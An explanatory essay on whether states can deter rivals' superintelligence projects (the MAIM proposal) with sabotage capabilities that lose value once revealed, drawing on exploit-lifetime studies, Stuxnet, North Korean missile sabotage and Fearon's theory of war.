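# Deterring with sabotage capabilities that must stay secret to work

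## What does it mean to deter an AI project with a secret capability?

Deterrence is the use of threats to persuade another party not to do something. A threat can only persuade someone who knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically wipe out life on the planet in response to any American nuclear strike. The Soviet ambassador tells the Americans about the machine only after a rogue American general has ordered such a strike. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that keeping the machine secret defeats its purpose.

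The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the scene to introduce a harder problem than the one in the film. The Soviets' machine would have worked just as well after they announced it, and a tank or a missile also still works once an opponent knows about it. Other capabilities work only while they are secret. Green and Long's example is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers understood which weaknesses these techniques exploit, they could fix them, and the techniques would largely or entirely stop working. Revealing such a capability to deter an opponent may therefore ruin it. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities, and the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, which describes their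 research project, defines them as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective.

A prominent proposal for keeping states from racing to build extremely powerful AI faces the same difficulty, because it relies on the threat that rivals would sabotage the attempt. A sabotage capability is any means of damaging, degrading or delaying a rival's project, whether through its computers, staff or buildings. Many of these capabilities are clandestine in Green and Long's sense.

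### What a deterrent threat needs

McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, describes deterrence as coercive means that a state holds in reserve to change an adversary's calculation of costs and benefits. Of the two main forms, deterrence by denial discourages an action by convincing the adversary that it will fail, as an army does when it is plainly able to hold a border. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that could leave the adversary worse off even if the action succeeds, such as sanctions, retaliatory air strikes or, at the extreme, the destruction of cities. The distinction is usually credited to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, and the Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces it to his 1960 essay *Deterrence and Power*.

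Both kinds of threat require a capability, the will to use it, and a rival who knows of both. A threat is credible to the extent that the rival believes the threatening state can and will act. McCallion illustrates the two ways a threat can fail with a gunman whose victim may think "you don't have the guts" or "you can't shoot straight". Writers on nuclear deterrence have worried mostly about doubts over will. It was never obvious that an American president would risk Washington to defend Berlin, but nobody in Moscow doubted that American missiles existed. With secret sabotage, the rival may also doubt the capability, since there is no parade or test launch to observe.

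McCallion adds a condition that hawkish accounts tend to leave out, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called assurance. "One more step and I'll shoot" deters only if it also means "and if you stop, I won't". A state that quietly damages a rival's project whatever the rival does is waging a campaign of attrition, which gives the rival no reason to change course.

### A hidden capability and a hidden sponsor

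"Secret" can mean that the target does not know an operation is possible, or that nobody knows who carried it out. American officials distinguish between covert and clandestine operations, but Pasquale and Johnson (2019), in *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument*, complain that people keep confusing the two. A covert operation hides its sponsor, though anyone may be able to see its effects. They suggest that the United States might plausibly have denied any part in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan if one of the helicopters had not crashed there. A clandestine operation hides the activity itself, as when an intelligence service recruits an informant. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) makes much the same distinction, and notes that both the activity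 and the American role in it may be classified when an operation takes place in cyberspace.

A clandestine capability is a means that a state has and may never have used. It stays usable because the target does not know about it beforehand. The sponsor's identity is a separate secret, and a state can keep either one without the other. It could show a rival that it can get inside the rival's computers while denying responsibility for every past intrusion, or admit to an old attack while still concealing the method. Anonymity protects the saboteur from retaliation but does very little to preserve the capability. If an unknown party wrecked a data centre, the owner would know at once that such an attack was possible and would start looking for how it happened, even if nobody ever identified the culprit.

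### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the proposal that raises these questions for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) put it forward in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that reached it alone might be able to dominate every other state, and a state that reached it and lost control of it would endanger them all. Rivals would see their survival at stake in both cases, so the paper predicts that they would disable the project first. Insiders might tamper with the model, hackers might quietly degrade its training or attack the cooling and power of its data centres, and states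 might use missiles as a last resort. The paper calls any such attack a maiming attack and places the options on an escalation ladder that begins with espionage. It argues that a government that expects these attacks will not make an outright bid for AI dominance. It presents MAIM as a description of the great powers' current situation, and as something that needs deliberate upkeep. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues against MAIM, calls it probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that the race for superintelligence will end in conflict.

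MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that deters by punishment, since each side can absorb a first strike and still annihilate the other. MAIM deters mainly by denial, because it threatens the rival's project itself. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They write that it does not depend on retaliation or on anyone identifying the attacker. This seems right as far as it goes. A project that somebody will probably wreck is a bad investment no matter who wrecks it, so hiding the attacker's identity does little to weaken MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also classes the core threat as denial, but notes that the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, where states threaten assets unconnected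 with AI, is punishment.

### The target can repair the weakness

Ordinary military denial relies on the deterring state's own forces, which an invader can try to outmatch but cannot simply remove. Denial by sabotage relies on weaknesses inside the rival's project, such as a flaw in a program, an employee open to blackmail, or a supplier nobody checks. The rival can therefore repair the weakness on which the threat depends. A rival that doesn't know about the weakness has no reason to hold back, but one that knows enough to be sure of it may well know enough to fix it.

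The usual tools of computer sabotage depend on secrecy. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a zero-day in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, is all a state needs to spy on the AI projects of most companies. Once the software's makers learn of the flaw, it is by definition no longer a zero-day, and they can patch it. Access, an existing foothold in the target's systems, supply chain or staff, is similarly vulnerable because a search for intruders can end it. A countermeasure is anything the target does to cancel a capability, from patching a flaw to moving the whole project elsewhere. Even without disclosure, these capabilities have a shelf life, the time an unused one keeps working before the target happens to fix the flaw or close off the access.

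Suppose an AI project costs *C*, would succeed with probability *p* if nobody interfered, and is worth *V* if it succeeds. Its government expects to gain *pV* − *C*. If that government believes sabotage will ruin the project with probability *s*, the expected gain falls to (1 − *s*)*pV* − *C*, and the project is no longer worth attempting once *s* exceeds 1 − *C*/(*pV*). For example, if the project costs 20, is worth 100 if it succeeds, and has a 50 percent chance of success without interference, the threshold is 60 percent.

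Deterrence depends on the rival's estimate of *s*. If a saboteur has a 90 percent chance of success but the rival puts it at 5 percent, the project goes ahead. The Soviets make this mistake in *Dr. Strangelove* by keeping their doomsday machine secret. Suppose instead that the saboteur proves its capability and the rival now believes the 90 percent figure. Besides going ahead or giving up, the rival can fix the weakness at some cost *r* and then proceed. If the repair is complete, that beats giving up whenever *r* is less than *pV* − *C*, which in the example is 30, or one and a half times the cost of the whole project.

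A larger prize hurts the deterring state in two ways. If the prize is 1,000 instead of 100, the rival will pay up to 480 for a repair, and the chance of sabotage needed to stop an unrepaired project rises from 60 to 96 percent. MAIM concerns the case where governments think the prize is about as large as a prize can be. MIRI also makes the second point, arguing that denial may lack force unless it can all but guarantee failure. It doubts that sabotage can do so, partly because in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects and both projects continued, more slowly.

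Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, have raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a government loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it has little reason to stop. In the terms above, a government saves only *C* by giving up in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race, since that government must spend heavily on hardening its project, which leaves less for research. This answer has some merit. But the hardening they count as a benefit also destroys a clandestine capability, so a deterring state with only one way in would lose its whole threat and gain only a delay.

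How much disclosure weakens a sabotage threat depends on the vulnerability it exploits. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building underground could take three to five times as long as building normally. Rivals already know such missiles exist, so a threat to use them reveals little. Disclosure mainly undermines quieter, less escalatory means, which a government would presumably prefer to use first. The effect also depends on how much is disclosed. Telling an engineer that someone could get into their systems helps them much less than naming the faulty program. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long treat the choice to disclose as depending partly on whether the adversary could respond.

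Still, a possible target can start fixing its weaknesses without waiting for a rival to disclose a particular way of attacking. For example, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr proposes that the country hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure.

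*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends two things that are hard to have together. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage rival AI projects to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows of it and knows that everyone else does. They then urge states to expand their stock of cyberattacks on AI projects, and cite as an advantage of some of these attacks that they leave few overt signs of intrusion. A state can make its willingness to attack common knowledge by announcing it, but it can't reveal a particular zero-day and expect it to stay usable.

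A state whose sabotage capability must stay secret can say nothing, but then it makes no threat. It can claim to have the capability, but the rival may dismiss the claim as a trick. It can send a costly signal, an act that persuades because a bluffer would lose too much by copying it. For example, it can burn a capability, which means deliberately using or disclosing it in the knowledge that this will probably end its usefulness. The rival may then believe that the burned capability was real and wonder whether there are others. Or the state can decide that a capability that won't stay usable for long is better used now than saved, and sabotage the project without first trying to deter it. This incentive is known as use-or-lose pressure.

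## Why do sabotage capabilities stop working once they are revealed?

Sabotaging a computer system usually takes four things: a flaw to exploit, access to it, knowledge of how the target works, and a payload, which is the code that does the damage. In *A Matter of Time*, the political scientist Max Smeets includes the type of flaw, access and payload among the features that explain why some cyberweapons expire sooner than others. Knowledge of the target also affects how long a weapon lasts, because it goes out of date whenever the target upgrades or rearranges its systems.

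The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 took months of preparation, during which the hackers studied the networks and collected operators' login details. They then took almost 60 substations offline and left more than 230,000 people without electricity for several hours (Smeets 2018, *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*). If the power companies had noticed the intrusion in November, they might have been able to stop the attack by changing some passwords.

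### What the target can do with each kind of disclosure

A target that learns of a flaw can patch it, or switch off the affected feature until a patch exists. Even a small leak may be enough to expose the flaw. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) write that experienced exploit developers can find a bug from just a hint that it exists in a particular piece of code. Other researchers then search the same code, and may also find nearby flaws that the saboteur was saving.

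Using a capability also reveals it, at least to a target that notices. Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* points out that people can share an exploit, unlike a missile, in a simple text file. A target that captures the attacking code can study it and perhaps use it against the attacker.

If the target learns that somebody has access, it can search for intruders, cancel passwords and rebuild machines. Recorded Future's *The 4th in the 5th* says that time favours the attacker until the break-in, because the attacker has to compromise only one system, but then favours the defender, who may be able to uncover the whole intrusion from a single trace. Recorded Future sells information about cyber threats and gives no figures for how often this happens, but the logic is sound. A saboteur who loses access also needs time to regain it. According to an article from the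 think tank CIRSD, a state cannot launch a sophisticated attack within hours, or even days, on a reasonably well-defended target that it has not already infiltrated.

A saboteur's knowledge of a target can become outdated even if nothing leaks. Ablon and Bogart explain that an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail on a live machine that is busier or has different language files installed. A target that learns which of its systems a rival has studied can deliberately reconfigure them, leaving the saboteur with an untested attack. The saboteur may not know this has happened without accessing the systems again, which risks discovery.

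Finally, a target that learns what the payload would damage can protect that thing directly, regardless of who attacks or how. An AI developer worried that someone might tamper with a half-trained model could keep copies on machines with no network connection. It could also disconnect the whole project from the internet, which requires no knowledge of any particular flaw but makes work harder for everyone there.

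In the calculation from the previous section, all of these disclosures help the rival by lowering *r*, the cost of repair.

### Exploits, footholds, insiders and suppliers

A state can get into a rival's project in several ways, and they don't all perish for the same reasons.

| Means | How it can end with no leak | What a specific leak allows | What a vague warning allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exploit | The software's maker patches or rewrites the code | A patch | Very little, unless the warning points to a product |
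| Planted foothold | A routine rebuild or scan removes it | Removal, along with anything connected to it | A search that may well find it |
| Recruited insider | The person changes jobs or has second thoughts | Dismissal, arrest, or feeding the person false information | Stricter vetting and tighter limits on what each employee can touch |
| Supply-chain compromise | The target changes supplier or equipment | Replacement of every affected part | Inspection, which may miss it |

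The foothold looks like the most fragile of these. It sits on the target's machines, where a search could find it and almost any clean-up could remove it by accident. The saboteur can keep an exploit safely in their own files, but it depends on code that somebody else maintains and can change. Insiders are harder to rank. A software update does not remove them, and they can report changes that would make an outsider's knowledge out of date. But an insider can confess, and an arrest may lead investigators to everything that person touched.

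A compromise in the supply chain could last longest, particularly in hardware. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) mentions that someone can introduce a weakness into a chip during its design or manufacture. A software update can't remove a bad chip, although it may sometimes work around one. Replacing thousands of chips would be slow and expensive, so disclosure might leave the capability partly intact for a while. However, the target would also learn exactly which supplier to stop using. This comparison is inferred from how each means of sabotage works, since only exploits have good public measurements.

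### How long an exploit lasts in secret

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from a private research group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat the collection as a rough stand-in for a capable state's arsenal. The records run from 2002 to 2016 and leave out perhaps 20 to 30 exploits too sensitive to share. In March 2016, when the records end, about 40 percent of the exploits were dead, meaning that the public knew of the flaw, and 38 percent were alive. The rest either had an uncertain status or worked only on old versions of the software, because its makers had rewritten the code without realising that it contained a security flaw.

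Ablon and Bogart estimated shelf life from the 127 exploits with a clear status and a known date of discovery, measuring the time from the group's discovery of a flaw to an outsider's discovery of it. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years, and the median was 5.07. Outsiders found a quarter of the flaws within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on extrapolation. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of discovery, which for an average of 6.9 years is roughly 13 percent a year.

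The study found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long an exploit would last. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference, although the sample may have been too small to show one. A state that wants to deter somebody for a decade therefore has no reliable way to stock up on exploits that will last. Exploits whose flaws the group had bought from outsiders lasted an average of 1.4 years, but there were only a handful of them.

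Ablon and Bogart also estimated the share of a stockpile that outsiders would find in a given period. The median was 0.87 percent for 90 days and 5.76 percent for a year. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40 percent. The yearly figure looks low beside their survival curve, on which a quarter of exploits last less than 18 months. But it is a median, and the standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points, so the share must have been much higher in some years. The survival analysis also excludes 80 of the 207 exploits, including some in abandoned software that nobody will patch.

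Herr and colleagues found much higher rates of rediscovery in public records. They collected more than 2,600 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found that 12.7 percent had at least two independent discoverers. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), about 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. After three months the Android rate was already 20.2 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in the RAND data.

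The two studies counted different things. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws reported to the software's maker, and counted a second report only if it arrived before a patch was public. Reported flaws are probably easier to find than those a specialist finds for a government customer. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection of flaws with what the public later discovered, which is closer to a state's situation. But their data come from one supplier and remain secret, so nobody else can check them. Herr and colleagues admit that they cannot say how their rates apply to an intelligence agency's stock. They note that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, a 2017 release of American hacking tools, but warn against reading much into such a small sample.

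A state should therefore expect to lose between 5% and 20% of its exploits in a year, even if it tells nobody about them. The lower figure seems more plausible for a carefully chosen arsenal, at least before AI systems became good at finding flaws.

The public record also doesn't show which flaws rivals find in secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this problem with the RAND study in discussing how the American government decides whether to disclose flaws. For deterrence, the worry is that a rival that privately finds a flaw can fix its own machines and keep quiet. The deterring state would then go on relying on a capability that no longer worked.

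A capability also can't outlast an exploit it depends on. Suppose that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, that the foothold needed to use it lasts one year on average, and that each fails at a constant rate independently of the other. The combination then lasts 1/(1/6.9 + 1/1) years on average, or about ten and a half months. The one-year figure is only an assumption, but with any similar figure, keeping the exploit secret for longer would help little because the foothold would usually be lost first.

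### Smeets on perishable weapons

All weapons eventually lose their value, as missiles corrode and defences improve. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in degree, because they generally expire sooner, and also in kind. The difference in kind is presumably that the intended victim can repair the weakness they depend on.

Smeets develops six propositions about why some capabilities expire sooner than others, covering the attacker and the defender as well as the technology. The same exploit may last years against a careless ministry but only weeks against a well-run bank. A government that expects sabotage of a project it considers vital will probably defend it more like the bank would. The averages from the RAND study may therefore overstate how long exploits last against the targets a deterring state cares about most.

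Smeets concludes that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers and changes how states have to fund their cyber programmes. An air force can buy a bomber and fly it for decades, but a cyber force has to keep paying for replacements. In *The Strategic Promise*, Smeets adds that the expense is worst for a state that wants to respond in several areas of conflict, since it must develop and maintain capabilities for each. A state trying to hold every rival AI laboratory at risk would face similar costs. Smeets also suggests that cyberweapons' short life may help explain why states have used them less than they have used espionage tools.

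### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case of computer sabotage against a state's strategic project, and Reinhold and Reuter (2021) treat its exposure in 2010 as the moment such state capabilities came to light. The United States and Israel aimed it at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Smeets draws on the journalist David Sanger's account of the operation, known as Olympic Games, which began under President George W. Bush. Bush had complained that his only options seemed to be letting Iran get the bomb or going to war to stop it. The sabotage was meant to cripple Iran's progress for a while and persuade Israel that an airstrike was unnecessary.

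The operation had all four parts of a sabotage capability. It used four zero-days in Microsoft software. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the malware had to get in on removable drives. The plant enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges, and the malware's makers knew how these were arranged and which industrial controllers ran them. The payload changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings.

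Much of Stuxnet's effect depended on secrecy. The Iranians could see that machines were failing but not why, and Smeets writes that superiors dismissed some of the country's leading engineers as incompetent. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated from international inspectors' counts that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. This is the usual figure for the damage, but centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, and nobody outside Iran knows how many of the losses Stuxnet caused.

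In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found the Stuxnet malware while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computers in Iran. Over the following months, researchers at the security company Symantec and the German specialist Ralph Langner worked out what the code was for. Siemens, which made the controllers, released a tool to detect and remove it. By December, Microsoft had patched the flaws that Stuxnet exploited. Iran cleaned its computers, and in November it stopped enrichment at Natanz for several days. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused trouble with a limited number of centrifuges.

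According to the inspectors, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010. Iran made up that loss in about a year, and by February 2011 more than 5,000 were enriching uranium. The plant's stock of low-enriched uranium grew throughout.

Iran was already replacing broken machines before anyone had found the malware, so the disclosure probably doesn't explain its recovery. But the discovery made it much harder to repeat the attack by the same route. It ruined the four zero-days, and Iran learned that removable drives were dangerous and its engineers learned to distrust their own instruments. That distrust may have mattered most, because it protected them against later attacks that used different flaws.

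### "Left of launch"

Much less is known about the American effort against North Korean missiles, which Green and Long use as their example of a clandestine capability. "Left of launch" is military jargon for acting against a missile before it takes off, because the earlier part of a timeline is on the left. In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, in the hope of spoiling test launches in their first seconds. They added that many North Korean launches had failed since then, including 88 percent of those of a medium-range missile called the Musudan. They did not say which weaknesses the Americans were exploiting.

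The failure rate is weak evidence of sabotage because it comes from only eight launches, seven of which failed. The Musudan was a new missile for North Korea, which tested it in a hurry during 2016, often within weeks of the previous failure. If such a missile had a 70 percent chance of failing on each launch without interference, at least seven of eight launches would fail about a quarter of the time. That calculation treats the launches as independent, and an undiagnosed design fault would make a run of failures more likely. Sanger and Broad themselves reported that sceptics blamed bad manufacturing, incompetence and disgruntled insiders.

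North Korea then successfully tested a new intermediate-range missile in May 2017 and its first intercontinental missiles in July. The news reports may have led its engineers to find and fix the weakness. But the new missiles, which used a different engine, may simply have been better than the Musudan, or the sabotage may never have achieved much. An outsider who sees only the launches can't tell which explanation is right. North Korea may not have known either, which matters for deterrence because a government that blames its own engineers for a failed test has no reason to fear a saboteur.

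Green and Long describe an older case with a clearer sequence of events. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the capability to the Soviets, who did make their submarines quieter. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to track them.

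### Slow repairs and quick replacements

The submarine story also shows that a lost capability can come back, and several writers think the fragility of cyberweapons is overstated. In *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, Hall and Rowe dispute the common view that an attacker can use such a weapon only once. The weapon may keep working until the target has detected the attack, worked out which flaw it used, analysed the code, and written and installed a patch. Stuxnet fits their argument, since it ran undetected for a long time and Microsoft then needed about half a year to patch everything.

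Many owners never install the patch. Herr and colleagues note that users and organisations often put off installing patches for months or longer, so a publicly known flaw can still be useful to an attacker. Ablon and Bogart cite the Conficker worm, which still infected nearly a million machines six years after the patch came out. This is good evidence about the average computer but weaker evidence about a closely guarded AI project, whose owners would have the staff and motive to install a patch the same day.

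Some weaknesses are hard to remove even for a diligent owner. Ablon and Bogart call 13 of the 207 exploits in the RAND data immortal, because they affected products that nobody maintained any more. Industrial control systems often run old software, since updating them may mean halting whatever they control. Data centres depend on such systems for power and cooling, so sabotage through the building might keep working for longer after disclosure than sabotage through the model's own code. Other weaknesses are part of the physical design. The Soviets could not fix a noisy submarine with a patch and had to build quieter ones.

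A well-funded service can also replace what it loses. Baiardi and Sammartino argue in *Cyber Warfare* that people exaggerate how fragile a cyberweapon is because they look at it apart from the larger system it belongs to. The attacker's infrastructure can update a weapon's parts even after the weapon has reached its target. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) similarly counts tools, infrastructure and organisational practices as part of a cyber capability, along with the flaws it exploits. Patching those flaws does not remove the other parts.

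The figures on replacement favor the attacker. After finding a suitable flaw, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit, and they finished 71 percent of their exploits within a month. Ablon and Bogart conclude that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Keeping spares also helps a great deal. If a state has three interchangeable exploits and each has a 13 percent chance of becoming unusable within a year, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 455.

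That calculation assumes that each exploit fails independently, but exploits often fail together. Some researchers look for a single pattern of error across many products, and Ablon and Bogart warn that if someone else discovers the pattern, a patch could disable the whole capability at once. When an exploit is exposed, its developers have to check whether their other exploits share any of its building blocks. A state with three exploits that rely on the same trick could lose them all to one patch, so counting them as three overstates its capability.

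The supply of new exploits is also not guaranteed. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) asks whether even the United States has the suppliers and purchasing arrangements to support more frequent offensive operations, particularly against China. Smaller states would presumably have more difficulty supporting such operations.

The 22 days also exclude the time needed to find the flaw and to get back inside the target. The second delay could be decisive for a deterring state. If rebuilding a foothold takes eight months and the rival needs six to finish its project, the new foothold will come too late, however many exploits the state has stored.

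## Why can't a state simply say that it has the capability?

When the Soviet ambassador in *Dr. Strangelove* tells the Americans about the Doomsday Machine, General Buck Turgidson calls it "an obvious commie trick". He is wrong, but his suspicion is reasonable, because a Soviet Union without the machine would have had just as good a reason to claim it had one. Green and Long expect a government to react similarly if a rival says it can switch off that government's missiles but won't explain how.

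Suppose a state announces that it can wreck a rival's AI project whenever it likes. If the rival believes this and gives up, the state has stopped the project without having to sabotage it. A state without the capability could make the same announcement and would gain even more from it, because it has no other way to stop the project, whereas a state whose sabotage works 80 percent of the time will probably stop it anyway. The rival should therefore expect bluffers to make the claim at least as readily as states that have the capability, so hearing it should not change the rival's mind.

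### Private information and reasons to lie

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of this problem. Fearon, a political scientist, wanted to know why rational governments fight when a settlement in advance would spare both sides the losses of war. In one example, two states are dividing 100 dollars, and a war over the money would cost each of them 20. If each is sure that it would win, each expects to get 80 by fighting, and no division of 100 dollars gives both of them 80. They can't both be right, so if they shared what they know about their armies, they would find a division that both prefer to war. Fearon asks why they don't share this information.

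His answer is that governments have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or scare off challengers. It may also hide its strength if revealing it would make its forces vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. A state with a secret sabotage capability has both motives. It wants the rival to believe the capability exists, but not to know enough to counter it.

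Fearon uses a model to show why talk doesn't help. State A decides how much of some disputed good to seize, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. A doesn't know how bad a war would be for B. Before A moves, B can announce anything it likes without penalty. If some announcement led A to seize less, B would make it whether or not it was willing to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that A seizes the same amount whatever B announces, and that the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent. The proof assumes that A doesn't choose at random between amounts to seize. Fearon suspected that the result holds without that assumption, but could not prove it.

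Talk can carry information in other settings even when there is no penalty for lying, such as when a buyer tells a seller that they are serious about negotiating. This works when speakers in different positions want different reactions. A state trying to stop a rival's AI project wants the rival to give up whether or not the state can sabotage the project, so the rival has especially strong reason to ignore its claims.

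A true warning can fail for the same reason. In July 1914 Germany secretly backed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and he meant it. But the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whatever it intended, so they paid little attention to the warning.

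Fearon's other main example, the war between Japan and Russia in 1904, is closer to the problem of secret sabotage because the Russians doubted Japan's capability, whereas the Germans had doubted Russia's will. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. According to Fearon, nearly all historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russia refused to make serious concessions because it thought Japan was too weak to attack.

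Japan could not convince the Russians that its army was good just by saying so, since they had no reason to believe it. It might have persuaded them by explaining how it planned to win, but they could then have prepared for the attack and made it less likely to succeed. A state with a hidden way into a rival's data centre faces the same choice.

Fearon had a doubt about this part of his own theory. If hidden capabilities often mattered, leaders who met unexpected stubbornness in a crisis should sometimes have concluded that the other side was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. Hidden capabilities may therefore cause fewer wars than his theory suggests. This is also discouraging for a state that hopes its rival will infer a secret capability from its confidence, since the rival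 may attribute that confidence to determination.

### Why missiles can go on parade

Nuclear weapons are a major exception to the rule that military secrets lose value when shared. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that Soviet leaders paraded their missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and journalists, and let American satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases. The Soviet government was otherwise very secretive, but it could reveal this much with little harm to its deterrent. An American general who knew everything about a Soviet missile still had no reliable way to stop it, and a single missile that got through could destroy a city.

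A nuclear state can show that it has submarines without revealing where they are. The Soviets could let satellites count their submarines in port and still hide them on patrol. For a software exploit, the most convincing evidence is a description of the flaw, which is what the state needs to keep secret.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this means no level of detail works well for a cyber threat. A threat specific enough to convince the target usually also lets the target defeat it, by patching the flaw or rearranging its defences. A vague threat is safe to make but looks just like a bluff. They conclude that cyber operations are generally much better for winning a contest than for deterring one. Their later book, *Elements of Deterrence*, extends the argument to other kinds of force. As Kroenig summarises it, a visible demonstration may help a state coerce its rival but undermine the state's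 own attempts at deception.

They call the difficulty with cyber threats a commitment problem, because the target can't credibly promise not to use what it learns. Their historical example is Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn the United States that it could destroy the Pacific Fleet at anchor, because the Americans could not have promised to leave the fleet there. In the second of Fearon's main explanations for war, states likewise fail to settle because one of them would later break the deal. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats commitment as the more serious problem.

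A rival may take a bare claim as a sign that the state probably lacks the capability. Even a vague announcement could prompt a search, so a state that has access risks losing it by speaking, while a bluffer has no access to lose. This is the reverse of a costly signal, which a bluffer would be unwilling to send.

Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions. An attacker that has hidden devices in hardware the target can't reach in time could reveal the threat while it still works. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, succeeds when the ransom costs less than rebuilding the system. But if a threat works only until the target repairs its systems, any concession may be temporary. For example, a government that halted its AI project because of a rival's foothold could restart it once it had removed the foothold.

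### A worked example of disclosure

Whether a state should prove its capability depends on how much of it would still work afterward. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A rival is considering a project that costs *C* = 60, is worth *V* = 100, and will certainly succeed if nobody interferes. A state has a hidden sabotage capability that would stop the project with probability *s* = 0.8. The rival doesn't know this, and believes there is a probability *p* = 0.3 that the capability exists. If the state proves that it does, the rival takes countermeasures, and only a share *r* of the original chance of success survives. (In the earlier calculation about repairs, *p* was the project's own chance of success and *r* was the cost of a repair.)

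Let *d* be the rival's estimate of the chance that sabotage succeeds. The rival proceeds if (1 − *d*)*V* is greater than *C*, which with these numbers means that *d* is below 0.4. The value of *d* is *ps* while the capability is hidden and *rs* once the state has proved that it exists.

| What the state does | Chance of sabotage the rival perceives | Actual chance of sabotage | Gain the rival expects | Rival's decision |
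|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.24 | 0.80 | 16 | Proceeds |
| Makes a bare claim | 0.24 | 0.80 | 16 | Proceeds |
| Proves it, with *r* = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 24 | Proceeds |
| Proves it, with *r* = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 8 | Proceeds |
| Proves it, with *r* = 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.56 | −16 | Stops |

The rival ignores the bare claim, so it has the same result as silence. Proof makes the rival's estimate of the danger accurate, partly by reducing the danger itself. With a fragile capability (*r* = 0.2), proof leaves the rival less worried than it was when it only suspected the capability, while with a durable one (*r* = 0.7), the rival gives up. Proof replaces *ps* with *rs*, so it raises the rival's perceived chance of sabotage only when *r* is greater than *p*.

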